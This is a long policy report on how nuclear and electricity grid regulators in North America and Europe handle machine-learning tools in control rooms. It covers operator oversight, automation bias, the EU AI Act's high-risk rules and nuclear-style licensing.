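Many guides assume that a person will carry out a task. Suppose a procedure requires a technician to confirm that a valve is open before an operator starts a pump. Software could read the valve's position sensor instead. But a technician standing beside the valve may also notice a leak or a stuck sensor, and those extra checks may not appear in any guide. A company that automates only the written task could lose them without realising it. Some regulations explicitly require a person. Section 50.54, for example, reserves the reactor's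 controls for licensed operators, and a guide could not remove that conflict with automation.

Some guides on control room habitability describe how to keep radiation low and the air breathable during an accident. The researchers suggested that if a plant ran autonomously, this guidance could focus on protecting equipment. That would make sense only if nobody would ever need to enter the room. But the automation is most likely to need human help during an unusual accident, which is also when the room is most likely to be dangerous.

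**Periodic testing.** This category contains the most guides. They assume that people will test equipment, monitor it and report the results at set intervals. ML could monitor a running pump's vibration continuously and detect wear that a monthly inspection would miss. But a standby pump produces no vibration until it starts, so the periodic test is the evidence that it will work in an emergency. A model trained on data from running pumps cannot replace that test.

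The researchers left open whether training should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems need a switch for handing control back to the operator. The answers depend on each other. If a system can hand over a task, the operator has to keep practising it in the training programme, even if they perform it only once in several years.

The other four categories are special calculations, tests before a plant starts up, safety-related software and radiation protection. In radiation protection, the guides reserve certain tasks for certified professionals, as the NRC's requirements do. A large language model (LLM) could draft a radiation report or keep track of the rules, but a certified professional would still have to do the reserved tasks.

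### From gaps to guidance

Southwest Research Institute recommended new guides on problems that span several subjects, such as the quality of training data and how to test for rare events. It also recommended guidance on failing safely, under which an AI system should detect when its inputs differ greatly from its training data, flag abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. Existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

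An NRC working group then considered nine options, set out in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). The group preferred five forms of guidance, from a desk guide for the agency's own staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. It was least keen on revising the old guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing or writing a new regulation. It recommended choosing the form of guidance that suited each subject area, starting where companies already had plans for AI, such as online monitoring of equipment.

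This lets the NRC start with the subjects it knows best. But an AI adviser in a control room would involve software, cybersecurity, training and human factors at once. Even if four separate documents each covered their own subject well, it could still be nobody's job to decide whether the operator and the adviser work safely together.

The agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a "tabletop" project in which the NRC and two national laboratories, Argonne and Sandia, worked through a preliminary safety analysis of machine learning that monitors equipment condition. Dennis expected the resulting research letter to offer ways of evaluating various uses.

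In October 2025, the NRC listed further work on its AI framework among its tasks for the next 12 months. It held its next workshop on 15 September 2026. The NRC describes the event as a discussion of its internal uses of AI and of "progress on regulatory and technical considerations" for the industry, and reports no decision or new guidance from it. In November 2026, two years after the assessment came out, the agency still described updates to its guidance as a possibility.

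### How three regulators scale their demands

The most developed statement of principle is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). It sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much they do without human involvement.

| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides under supervision or acts alone |
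|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one: the most freedom to deploy | Region two: less time to intervene, so the company must keep the model maintained and its performance from degrading |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three: a robust check of each output before anyone uses it | Region four: the AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must limit the damage |

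NIVA's document search fits region one. The regulators' example for region three is software that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems, and their example for region four is AI-optimised control and protection.

Regions three and four differ in whether people can verify an output in a reasonable time. An AI adviser that recommends how to respond to a leak belongs closer to region four if the operator has ten minutes to act and needs twenty to check the recommendation, even though the operator makes the decision. A company that considers only who makes the decision could place the adviser in region three and underestimate the risk.

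The consequences of a failure can also be indirect. In the regulators' example, an AI system with no connection to the reactor analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip may shut down the reactor, and the safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended.

The regulators favour the simplest technology that will do a job, and point out that AI may be the wrong choice. They know of no method for calculating how often an AI component will fail. Confidence may therefore have to come from the equipment around it, such as a conventional device that limits what the AI can do.

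Suppose an ML controller adjusts a valve, and engineers have shown that any position between 40% and 60% open is safe at the reactor's current power. A simple limiter could block every command outside that range, and nobody would need to explain how the model chose its commands. The limits would still have to change whenever the safe range did, such as after a cut in power. The limiter might also need to restrict how fast the valve moves, because a controller could stay within the range and still disturb the plant by repeatedly swinging the valve between 40% and 60%.

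### What the operator would have to learn

Operators cannot check many AI systems against a known rule the way they can check a conventional logic circuit. The three regulators warn that an operator may therefore reject an AI system's good advice, or come to accept all its advice and stop being a useful check on it.

The regulators want designers to decide how a person will notice that the AI needs human intervention, how control passes to that person and when it can return to the AI. Training may have to cover recognising an AI failure, taking over and restoring the system, and may have to be updated whenever the AI changes. This adds to the human factors work that plants already do for ordinary digital controls.

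They also raise the possibility of keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists. Without one, a company might decide that a good AI adviser lets it hire less experienced people, who would be the least able to notice bad advice. They say a machine that makes decisions could have "profound impacts" on operator licensing, but not how licensing should change. The human may or may not be responsible for the machine's behaviour.

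The regulators state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that if one country accepts an AI system, the other two do not have to accept it.

### Trying out a case before anyone applies

Companies at the NRC's September 2024 workshop asked for regulatory sandboxes (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). In a sandbox, regulators, companies and developers work through a realistic proposal together before anyone submits a real one.

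Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, had already run a pilot with two AI applications, one for targeting plant maintenance and one that would work in real time. The regulator, quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, said it did this because there was little established good practice to measure AI against. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) describes how the British pilot led to an international one, which included the Canadian regulator and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and then to a project called RegLab. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs RegLab, which is due to continue until September 2027.

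The IAEA contributes through ISOP, a network that promotes innovation at existing nuclear plants and has a working group on AI. It cooperated with the NEA on RegLab's first in-person workshop, which about 30 people attended in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

RegLab's first case was an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Participants wrote a mock safety case for the system and examined it over two workshops. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they saw value in catching deviations early but considered the technical justification an unsolved problem.

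Participants were most cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. For example, a limit may include a margin because engineers are unsure of a temperature inside the reactor. An AI that estimates the temperature more precisely could justify a smaller margin and more output, but if the estimate were wrong, the plant would no longer have the margin needed to absorb the error. For such decisions, participants wanted other barriers and a second method, such as a physics model or fixed rules, to corroborate the AI. They concluded that an explainable output was not enough when the stakes were high.

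Workshop participants also asked whether a regulator with access to live plant data, if it saw an anomaly at the same time as the operator and did nothing, might share responsibility for what followed.

RegLab recommended an expert group to write technical guidance on validation, uncertainty and the conditions under which an AI system may run. A second NEA project, AIxpertise, covers some of the same topics. OECD NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* describes a panel at which Canadian, German and American representatives called for internationally coordinated tests of AI methods. RegLab's case was hypothetical, so although it shows what regulators would ask for, it is still unclear whether a company could supply it.

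### Bye's map of the control loop

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), presented at a conference on nuclear risk in July, proposes starting the analysis from the job the AI does. Bye works at IFE, a Norwegian research institute, on an NEA project about people and technology in control rooms. The paper's central concept is the control loop, meaning every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including those that human operators perform.

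| Where the AI works | Example | What makes it acceptable, in Bye's view |
|---|---|---|
| Basic process control | Holding the level of a tank | Confined inputs and outputs, thorough testing and backup safety systems |
| Safety systems | Emergency shutdown | Not ready for AI, unless the safety claim rests on conventional systems |
| Control room | Filtering alarms, suggesting a diagnosis, working through procedures | Operators who can judge the advice and stay in control |
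| Outside the loop | Maintenance planning, searching past events | Time to check the output, and no hidden link to live operation |

Bye applies the three questions that the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. In the chemical industry, an ML agent learned to control a tank that a conventional controller could not. If a nuclear plant used a similar agent, confining and testing it would address the first two questions, and a separate safety system would limit the consequences.

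Bye contrasts AI developers, who are pleased with 94% correct answers, with nuclear control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails no more than once in a million demands, engineers would need about three million independent trials without a failure (solving (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05 for n). The number of trials needed is a strong reason to base the safety claim on conventional equipment.

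A program can also move into the loop when its use changes. One that searches past events is outside the loop while engineers use the results to plan improvements. If a company connects the same program to a screen that gives operators live advice, it enters the loop, and Bye would then apply the requirements for a control room adviser. A mistake in offline maintenance work can affect operators later, by leaving a hidden fault that they discover only when they need the equipment.

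Bye separates trustworthiness, a property of the software, from trust, the user's attitude. Operators may trust a system that is wrong or distrust one that is right. An example with invented figures shows why this matters for a safety analysis. Suppose an AI adviser misdiagnoses 2% of events and operators catch 95% of its mistakes. Leaving aside good advice that they wrongly reject, they act on a wrong diagnosis in one event in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05). If years of good advice make them less watchful and they catch only half the mistakes, this rises tenfold to one in 100, even though the software is no worse.

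Bye asks whether analysts should study the AI and the human separately or as one system, and the example supports studying them as one. Bye also thinks that most modern methods of human reliability analysis, which estimate how often people make errors, will still work because they start from the person's role. That seems right about the structure of the analysis, but analysts have little experience from which to estimate how often operators who have used an LLM for several years catch its mistakes.

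Bye firmly concludes that nobody should use AI in safety systems or in the control loop without human oversight and control. But oversight requires understanding, and Bye doubts that people who only monitor will keep the skills to intervene. One suggestion, which Bye calls a wild idea, is to have an LLM randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. This might work in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, but on shift the bad advice would create the hazard that operators are supposed to prevent.

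### Does the United States need a rule for AI?

Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece by Steve Saunders, argues that the United States lags behind other nuclear countries because it has no AI-specific rule. Saunders counts four American reactors with AI in live use. Two belong to Constellation, which he says uses AI to predict maintenance needs, plan fuel use and monitor core temperatures. He finds it contradictory that the NRC calls its rules sufficient while admitting that none of them is about AI.

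The two statements are compatible, because a regulation that requires a safety system to work applies whether the system contains relays, fixed software or a neural network. The comparison with other countries is also weak, because Saunders names no country with such a rule, and Canada and Britain created no new requirements when they signed the 2024 principles. The count of four reactors combines very different cases, including Diablo Canyon's document search and Purdue University's small research reactor.

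Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets companies make many changes to a plant without the NRC's prior approval, as long as the changes do not, for example, raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. The company makes that assessment itself, and the NRC can inspect it later. This works well for a replacement pump with a known failure rate, but an AI adviser may have no failure rate to put into the assessment.

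Regulators' early contacts with AI developers have been informal, as at Diablo Canyon. According to The Markup, Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC voluntarily, and the state-appointed committee that reviews the plant's safety learned of the project from the news. The committee later looked into it and had no safety concerns. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a research organisation, accepted that document search could be useful but doubted that the plant would stop there. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that riskier uses would need guardrails and regulation.

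NRC staff have conceded part of the critics' case. In Nextgov/FCW's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, Dennis called the regulations flexible enough for AI but said matters became "more nuanced" when someone had to verify that a system was explainable. Seven months later, Dennis told the NRC's workshop that without guidance, applicants and reviewers would struggle to judge whether an application was complete.

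A guide would probably be better for now than a new regulation, which would take years to write and would commit the NRC to requirements before it had reviewed many real applications. A guide is easier to revise, and it could state what evidence a company needs before it moves an AI tool from searching documents to advising operators. Until the NRC publishes one, each company has to decide for itself what evidence is enough.

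## What role do grid rules give operators who use machine learning?

Grid rules in North America and Europe leave decisions with the operator when a control room uses machine learning (ML) for advice, but they set few requirements for how the operator should check that advice. In 2024, NERC recommended, but did not require, that operators have the final input on actions that AI generates. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some grid tools from December 2027, though many tools now in use will probably fall outside that requirement.

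### What control rooms use

Forecasting is one of the established uses. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, had two machine learning tools in use by August 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large, flexible customers will draw. The other looks for anomalies when market prices spike or diverge. ERCOT described real-time recommendations for its operators as a potential use.

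Grid companies have also explored assistants built on language models. ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024) describes custom versions that answer staff questions about company policies, protocols and the procedures for a particular desk. Automated decision support was still mainly a research topic at that time.

One European control room already had an AI-based decision support tool called GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes as one of the first in a control room. It offers operators a set of plans for relieving congestion, which means keeping lines from carrying too much power. The operator chooses a plan and carries it out. The paper proposes that later versions work with other control room tools and cover the whole period from advance planning to real time.

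| Tool | Stage | Does it advise or act? |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and large-customer forecasts | In use in 2025 | Advises |
| ERCOT's price anomaly detector | In use in 2025 | Advises |
| Assistants for desk procedures | Custom versions possible in 2024 | Advise |
| GridOptions | In use in a European control room in 2025 | Advises |
| AI agents for grid studies | Test software in 2026 | Run simulations but do not operate the grid |

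The agents in the last row come from *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026). An engineer uses ordinary language to request a study, and the software starts the simulations and summarises the results. The paper lists traceability, human oversight and role-based access rights among the requirements for industrial use.

Progress has been slower at the American grid coordinator PJM. After its own trials, PJM (2024) concluded that AI had enormous potential but that realising it would take time. In October 2026 the company held its first summit on applying AI to its work, where board member Le Xie called for "responsible optimism" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). More tools may follow, because the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually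 Cast as a Grid Burden*).

### How advice can steer a decision

Before GridOptions, operators came up with the possible remedies and carried them out. Now the software proposes plans and the operator chooses among them. The operator still formally has full control, but which plans the software lists also matters.

Suppose the failure of one line would push another to 108% of its limit. A machine-learning tool proposes a switching plan that would bring the loading down to 97%, and a redispatch plan that would bring it to 94% at a higher cost. The operator can test both with the ordinary contingency analysis and pick the cheaper one. But a third line is due back from maintenance in 20 minutes. Its return would solve the problem without either plan, but it is missing from the tool's data. An operator who looks at the proposed plans first may miss this option, particularly if one of them already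 looks adequate, when they might have thought of it by studying the grid first.

Forecasts can influence decisions earlier and less visibly, and they can limit an operator's options even when the model isn't authorized to control equipment. If a model underestimates the evening's demand by 800 MW, the company may schedule too few power plants. An operator who notices the error at 17:00 may have no good remedy, because some plants need hours to start.

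### NERC's white paper

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper draws on an industry survey, treats the operator and the software as a team, and says the operator should have the final input on AI-generated actions. It is guidance, so ignoring it does not violate a reliability standard.

An operator's final say is more useful when there is more time to check the tool's plan. Suppose an operator has 15 minutes to correct a limit violation. If the tool needs two minutes to produce a plan, the call to the power plant takes three and the plant needs eight to change its output, the operator has two minutes to check the plan. In that time, most people could do little more than see whether the plan looks familiar. A 30-minute limit would leave 17 minutes, enough to run the contingency analysis and ask a colleague.

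The recommendation is also hard to apply to closed-loop control. If a company replaced the formula in automatic generation control with a learned model, nobody could approve each signal. "Final input" would have to mean choosing the model's limits and being able to suspend it.

Generative AI raises the separate problem of how much information the operator should see. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from a US national laboratory, discusses the technology alongside the principles of high-reliability organisations, which include deferring to expertise and being reluctant to simplify complex situations. Using a language model to condense 200 alarms into one paragraph is hard to reconcile with that reluctance to simplify, unless the operator can still open the full list.

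Some of NERC's more recent guidance on the AI boom concerns AI's demand for electricity. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* explains that a NERC working group published a voluntary guideline in May 2026 on data centres and other large customers, whose consumption can change rapidly or oscillate. The guideline may help operators cope with those customers, but it does not cover the software operators use.

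### What NERC's binding standards add

NERC's mandatory standards still apply when a company starts using machine learning. A certified operator must fill each covered position, and software cannot hold a certificate. Other standards address the quality of an operator's tools, whether or not they use machine learning.

NERC's TOP-010 standard requires companies that operate transmission to have a process for dealing with poor data or analysis in their real-time assessments, and to show operators the quality of both. It also requires a monitor that tells operators when the alarm processor has failed. This addresses the problem in Ohio in 2003, when operators did not know their alarm system had stopped.

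An ML alarm filter could fail while still running, by hiding an important alarm. The monitor would show a working system, so the operator would have no reason to look for the missing alarm. A recommendation tool could fall outside the standard's rules on analysis if the company did not use it in its real-time assessments.

Operators also have some control over when tools are unavailable. TOP-001 requires companies to give them the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and assessment systems, so an operator dealing with a storm can refuse to let engineers take such a tool offline for retraining. The retrained model may behave differently when it returns, but the rule doesn't give operators the right to test it first.

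### When does the AI Act treat a grid tool as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include "safety components" in the management and operation of electricity supply and certain other infrastructure. The Act's human oversight rules apply to a grid tool only if it is high-risk, so *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies* is too broad in claiming that grids must ensure human oversight because they are critical infrastructure.

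The Commission published draft guidelines on this class in May 2026. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises three conditions in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The provider must intend the system to be a safety component, its use must concern the operation of the infrastructure, and the state must have designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

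Under the draft, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It might detect a situation that could lead directly to physical harm, or supervise another system with a safety function. Tools that only inform people or improve efficiency do not qualify. The table gives the draft's main electricity examples, from the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*.

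| Tool | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, with human supervision | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several, and the operator decides |
| Finding anomalies for an operator to check | No | It enriches the operator's decision |
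| Finding anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Cameras, radar or drones that protect a site | Yes | They protect the infrastructure directly |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart. In both, a person receives the result, and most anomalies a control room wants to find concern grid stability or how power is distributed. A company could easily describe the same program as either one.

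The draft's treatment of outage warnings is also debatable. It correctly notes that a false warning does not create an outage, but a missed warning could be more serious if operators rely on the tool and have stopped looking for the signs themselves. The draft adds that other safety measures remain in place, which is convincing only as long as people keep using them.

There is no example of a tool that recommends switching or redispatch. The 2026 amendments help a little. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation are not safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one.

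A tool like GridOptions could fit either description, since it looks for efficient plans but also prevents overloads. If the control room tests every plan with its usual security analysis, and relays still protect the lines, a bad plan will probably waste money or time without endangering anyone. That is a reason to leave the tool outside the high-risk class. The argument would be much weaker for a tool that sent its plans straight to the equipment.

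Under the amended law, the provider determines a system's intended purpose. A TSO that builds a tool for its own control room is both provider and user, so it writes the description that largely determines the tool's classification. Authorities can disagree, but only after someone has examined the tool.

These examples may change, and the European Commission does not regard them as exhaustive. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

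### What oversight will require

The 2026 amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Article 14 deals with the design of a high-risk system. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
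- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

An advisory tool can easily meet the last requirement, because operators can switch it off and work as they did before. The requirement is harder for a controller to meet, because holding the last setting is not always safe. Spain's direct-current link to France did that during the 2025 blackout, when the setting no longer suited the grid. Designers would have to decide what a stopped controller should leave in place under several different grid conditions.

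Operators may need the software to explain its output, and ERCOT describes two useful techniques for this. SHAP gives each input a value for its contribution to a prediction. If SHAP attributes a redispatch recommendation mainly to a wind forecast, the operator can compare the forecast with current wind output. A counterfactual explanation shows how different inputs would have changed the result. It might show that the tool would recommend nothing if a certain line were back in service, and the operator could then call the field crew. Both techniques describe how the model reached its answer, but the operator still needs an independent check of whether the answer suits the grid.

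Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under the company's control for at least six months. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

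"Authority" may be the most important of these words for a control room. An operator who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation at three in the morning does not really oversee the system. Neither does an operator whose company questions every costly rejection but never asks why someone accepted a bad recommendation.

Logs would help investigators find out what happened. One expert told Utility Dive that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why", and Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs, because the report on the Czech outage of July 2025 appeared almost a year after the event. A TSO would need to preserve the relevant logs as soon as an incident occurred.

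### The dates after the 2026 changes

The high-risk rules for electricity supply were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Operators therefore do not yet have the protections of Articles 14 and 26, unless their company has adopted them early.

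A high-risk system already in use before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, or by August 2030 if a public authority uses it. A TSO that is not a public authority could therefore install a high-risk tool in November 2027 and not have to meet the oversight rules for years, while a TSO that installed the same tool in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. This gives companies a reason to install tools early, possibly before their staff are ready.

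For ML, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Retraining a model on last year's data might alter hundreds of recommendations without changing the design. A state-owned TSO also needs to know whether it counts as a public authority, because that could determine whether an older tool ever has to comply.

Companies that want to test a tool with regulators first should be able to do so in an AI sandbox. Each EU country must have at least one operating by 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules apply.

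### Where the Act meets the training rules

The System Operation Guideline requires training to be updated for new technologies. This duty probably extends to control room software, including ML tools, whatever their class under the AI Act. The guideline therefore matters more than the AI Act for forecasting tools and outage warnings.

The AI Act's training duty for ordinary tools has weakened. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but since July 2026 it has required them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A general online course about AI might satisfy the new wording, but it would not teach an operator that a particular forecast tends to be too low on cold, cloudy evenings.

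For a high-risk tool, the two laws are fairly compatible. Article 26 requires the person overseeing the tool to be competent, and the TSO can use the guideline's simulator training and certification to meet that requirement. For example, the TSO could replay a past disturbance on the simulator, feed the tool a false measurement and see whether the trainee rejects the tool's advice.

Neither law specifically requires that exercise. A TSO could explain automation bias in a lecture, update its training records and let its operators start using the tool. No one would find out whether they were competent unless an authority asked for evidence or something went wrong.

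### How well do operators use the advice?

There is less experimental evidence on grid operators than on the reactor crews who tested Limerick's new controls. A US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study of grid operators discusses a single pilot participant. A pilot can reveal a confusing display or instructions that do not work, but it provides almost no information about how often operators make mistakes. Even if one participant completed one trial perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

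Everyday use of GridOptions is more realistic, but it also does not show whether the tool helps operators. Operators choose among its plans and usually never learn what would have happened without it. A plan can look successful because the line failure it was meant to address never happened. Researchers need a simulator to compare how operators handle the same disturbance with and without advice.

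A useful experiment would include cases in which the advice is wrong. If the tool were always right, operators who accepted everything would get the best results, and the experiment would teach researchers nothing about oversight. Researchers should record how often operators accept bad plans, how often they reject good ones and how long they take. They should also measure workload. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems that AI might ease, but checking the tool's output also adds to operators' work.

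The number of operators needed for a study is a practical obstacle. Suppose half of operators accept a bad plan when they cannot see the predicted loading of each line, and a quarter accept it when they can. If each operator faced one bad plan, researchers would need about 58 operators in each group, or 116 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving each operator several cases would reduce the number, but operators who saw one obvious mistake would probably become more suspicious of the next recommendation.

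Few control rooms could release that many people from their shifts, so several TSOs would have to take part, each running the same scenarios on a model of its own grid. The annual joint training sessions required by the guideline already bring some of these operators together.

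## Would nuclear-style licensing and oversight suit AI in grid control?

Several nuclear practices would suit machine-learning (ML) tools in grid control rooms, especially testing on a realistic simulator and an independent check that can block a dangerous action. Requiring a government licence for every tool would probably add more burden than benefit. "Nuclear-style" regulation can mean licensing the people who use a tool, licensing the tool itself or overseeing the company, and each addresses different failures.

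| Proposal | Nuclear equivalent | What it would mean for a grid tool | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| License the people | The reactor operator's licence | Operators pass an outside test before they use ML tools | A capable operator gets bad advice and has no time to check it |
| License the tool | The NRC's approval of Limerick's digital protection system | A regulator approves one version for one network | The network or the use changes after approval |
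| Oversee the company | NRC inspections and industry peer review | Outsiders examine how the company chooses, tests and monitors its tools | A careful company misses a defect |

American nuclear plants are subject to all three. A grid regulator could adopt any one of them alone.

### Who wants to regulate AI like nuclear power?

Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A fairly new group of these works deals with domestic safety regulation, often with the NRC as a possible model. Several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate. Some also call for developers to show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

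Nobody can directly audit a deep-learning system against a regulation, because its behaviour emerges from training. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, accept this but want to keep and adapt the expert agencies of aviation and nuclear power. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that companies submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before a very large training run. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers similar approval rules, based on those of the NRC and the US aviation and drug regulators. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, also favours the nuclear approach, but calls the extinction risk that people often cite to justify it hypothetical and unproven.

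Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory government vetting of AI models would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. Other critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it shows which policies will not transfer.

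The arguments for and against the nuclear analogy are both weaker for grid tools. Belfield finds the analogy appealing because frontier training needs huge, visible computing facilities, so a regulator could concentrate on five to ten companies. A grid tool can be small enough to run on one graphics processor, and any grid company could install one. But it does one job on one network, so the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology mostly does not apply, and engineers can test the tool against a definite standard. The judgements that follow about grid control rooms are therefore this report's inferences from nuclear practice, not these writers' views.

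### A tool that recommends switching lines

Opening one line can relieve an overload on another, because power divides among all the available paths and removing a path changes the division. Engineers estimate the effect with a line outage distribution factor (LODF), the share of the opened line's flow that moves to another line:

new flow on line A = old flow on A + LODF × old flow on the opened line

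In an invented example, line A has a limit of 500 MW and carries 530 MW. Line B carries 200 MW, and the factor for A is −0.35, so opening B reduces the flow on A by 70 MW to 460 MW. The flow on line C rises from 330 to 430 MW, also within its limit of 500 MW. This remedy is much cheaper than redispatch because no power plant has to change its output.

Finding such moves on a large network is difficult because there are so many combinations of lines. In *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ML to narrow the search. They started with a model of about 15 million parameters that estimates the cheapest workable pattern of generation for a network. Then they trained it further on each target network, using examples with one line removed, so that it could rank the lines most worth opening. A conventional solver checks each candidate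 exactly, and the method keeps only those that respect the network's limits and reduce the cost.

On a synthetic 2,000-node Texas grid with 9.1 GW of added data centre demand, the method took no more than 50 seconds to find five lines to open, which cut generation costs by 32%. That scenario was extreme because the researchers had raised demand until the solver could only just find a workable state with every line in service. On a stressed model of the Polish grid, the best saving was 2.7%, about half of what a conventional solver found in 24 hours.

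The method does not check the N-1 criterion, so it can fix the present overload but leave the grid unable to survive the next failure. Suppose line D, carrying 300 MW, fails after the operator has opened line B, and 40% of D's flow moves to line C. Line C would then carry 550 MW, 50 MW above its limit. The method also does not consider whether generators stay in step after a disturbance, whether protection settings still suit the new layout, or the order in which operators should open the lines.

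A control room has already received advice of this general kind. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, identifies the TSO that uses GridOptions as TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of Germany's.

### Five nuclear practices, applied to the tool

A company that wanted to give its operators the switching tool could first test it on an accurate simulator of its own network, including protection settings and how generators respond to disturbances. These tests would catch the overload on line C, as well as a plan that opened lines in a dangerous order. Simulating 9,000 possible failures in each of 1,000 operating conditions, at 30 seconds per simulation, would occupy 100 processors for about a month. Crews would then need to try the finished tool, as in the integrated system validation planned for Limerick.

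Simulation would miss any mistake that the simulator shares with the tool. Suppose a damaged clamp means that line C can safely carry only 420 MW, but the company's database still lists its limit as 500 MW. The tool, the solver and the simulator would all accept a plan that puts 430 MW on the line.

Retesting after each change would catch recommendations that had become worse since the previous version. Engineers train this kind of model for one network, so a new substation or a new batch of training data could alter its advice. If the company retrained the model every month, a month-long test would have to run continuously. The company would need a full test for major updates and a short set of standard cases for routine ones, including every case the tool had previously got wrong. Retesting after updates would miss changes outside the software. A new large data centre could make an unchanged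 model unreliable without triggering a test. A fixed annual test, like the one reactor operators take, would catch some of these problems.

The company could also test its operators every year on a simulator with the tool switched off or giving bad advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also warns that people who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them when there are too many.

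Such a test would need a fair number of bad recommendations. An operator who accepts one in five bad recommendations would have a 51% chance of rejecting all three in a short test, but only an 11% chance of rejecting all ten in a longer one. A control room with 40 operators would have to cover 40 shifts a year to give each operator one day in the simulator, and trainers would have to invent plausible mistakes. People who expect a trick are more suspicious, so the test would not show how operators behave on an ordinary night after two years of good advice. Logs of how long operators look at each recommendation before accepting it might give some evidence of that.

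An independent check with the power to refuse an AI's plans would work during live operation. Section 53.740(f) requires something similar of new reactors that follow the grid's demands. On the grid, a separate program could run a contingency analysis on every switching plan and block those that fail. It would reject the plan to open line B because of what happens when D fails. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that checking AI proposals with conventional solvers is becoming a central design principle for power-system agents. The check would add some delay to each recommendation, and the company would have to maintain a second system, with its own data feed if the check is to be really independent. The check would also miss anything outside its calculations, such as a circuit breaker that field crews know to be unreliable.

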